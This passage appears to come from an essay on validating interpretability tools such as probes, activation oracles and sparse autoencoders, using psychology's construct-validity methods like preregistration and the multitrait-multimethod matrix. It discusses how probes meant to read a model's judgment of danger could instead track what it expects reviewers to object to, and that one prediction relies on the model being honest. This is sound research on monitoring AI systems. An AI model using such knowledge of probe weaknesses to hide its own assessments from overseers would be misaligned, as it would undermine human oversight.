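The company would have to write down the predictions before running the experiments, or it could explain away any that failed. Psychologists adopted this practice, called preregistration, only after many of their published results didn't replicate, so knowing about construct validity wasn't enough to prevent this.

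Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske made part of the method more exact in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They measured several qualities with several methods each. Different measures of one quality should agree, and they should agree more than measures of different qualities do. Suppose the company uses a probe and an activation oracle to measure both danger and whether the model expects reviewers to object. The correlations might be:

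| | Oracle: danger | Oracle: reviewers object |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: danger | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Probe: reviewers object | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The 0.70 is weaker support for the danger probe than it looks, because the probe agrees almost as well, at 0.66, with the oracle's reading of a different quality. If the probe's two scores also correlated at 0.85 with each other, sharing a method would raise correlations more than measuring the same quality does. Danger and objections might also occur together in the company's patches, so the company would need to include patches that have one without the other.

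Existing measures of SAE quality don't do well by this standard. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs during training, the metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. For four similar SAEs the average was 0.08, and two settings of the same probing metric had a correlation of −0.4. These metrics may measure different aspects of quality, in which case they aren't interchangeable evidence that an SAE is good.

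*CE-Bench* (2025) scores SAEs without labels or a language model as a judge, and it roughly reproduces SAEBench's ranking by interpretability. Since the two methods work differently, their agreement is some evidence that they measure the same thing, but that could still be how easy the latents are to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check findings from natural language autoencoders with other interpretability techniques and with changes to the prompt, which is closer to what Campbell and Fiske wanted.

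A failed prediction is also ambiguous because, as Cronbach and Meehl noted, the measure may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Psychologists at least know a good deal about how anxious people behave, whereas the last prediction on the company's list holds only if the model is honest.

A network of predictions also cannot separate two constructs that predict the same things. For example, a representation of what an extremely careful reviewer would conclude could pass every test on the company's list. The company could distinguish it from a representation of the model's own assessment only by finding patches where that assessment differs from the conclusion the model predicts for the reviewer.
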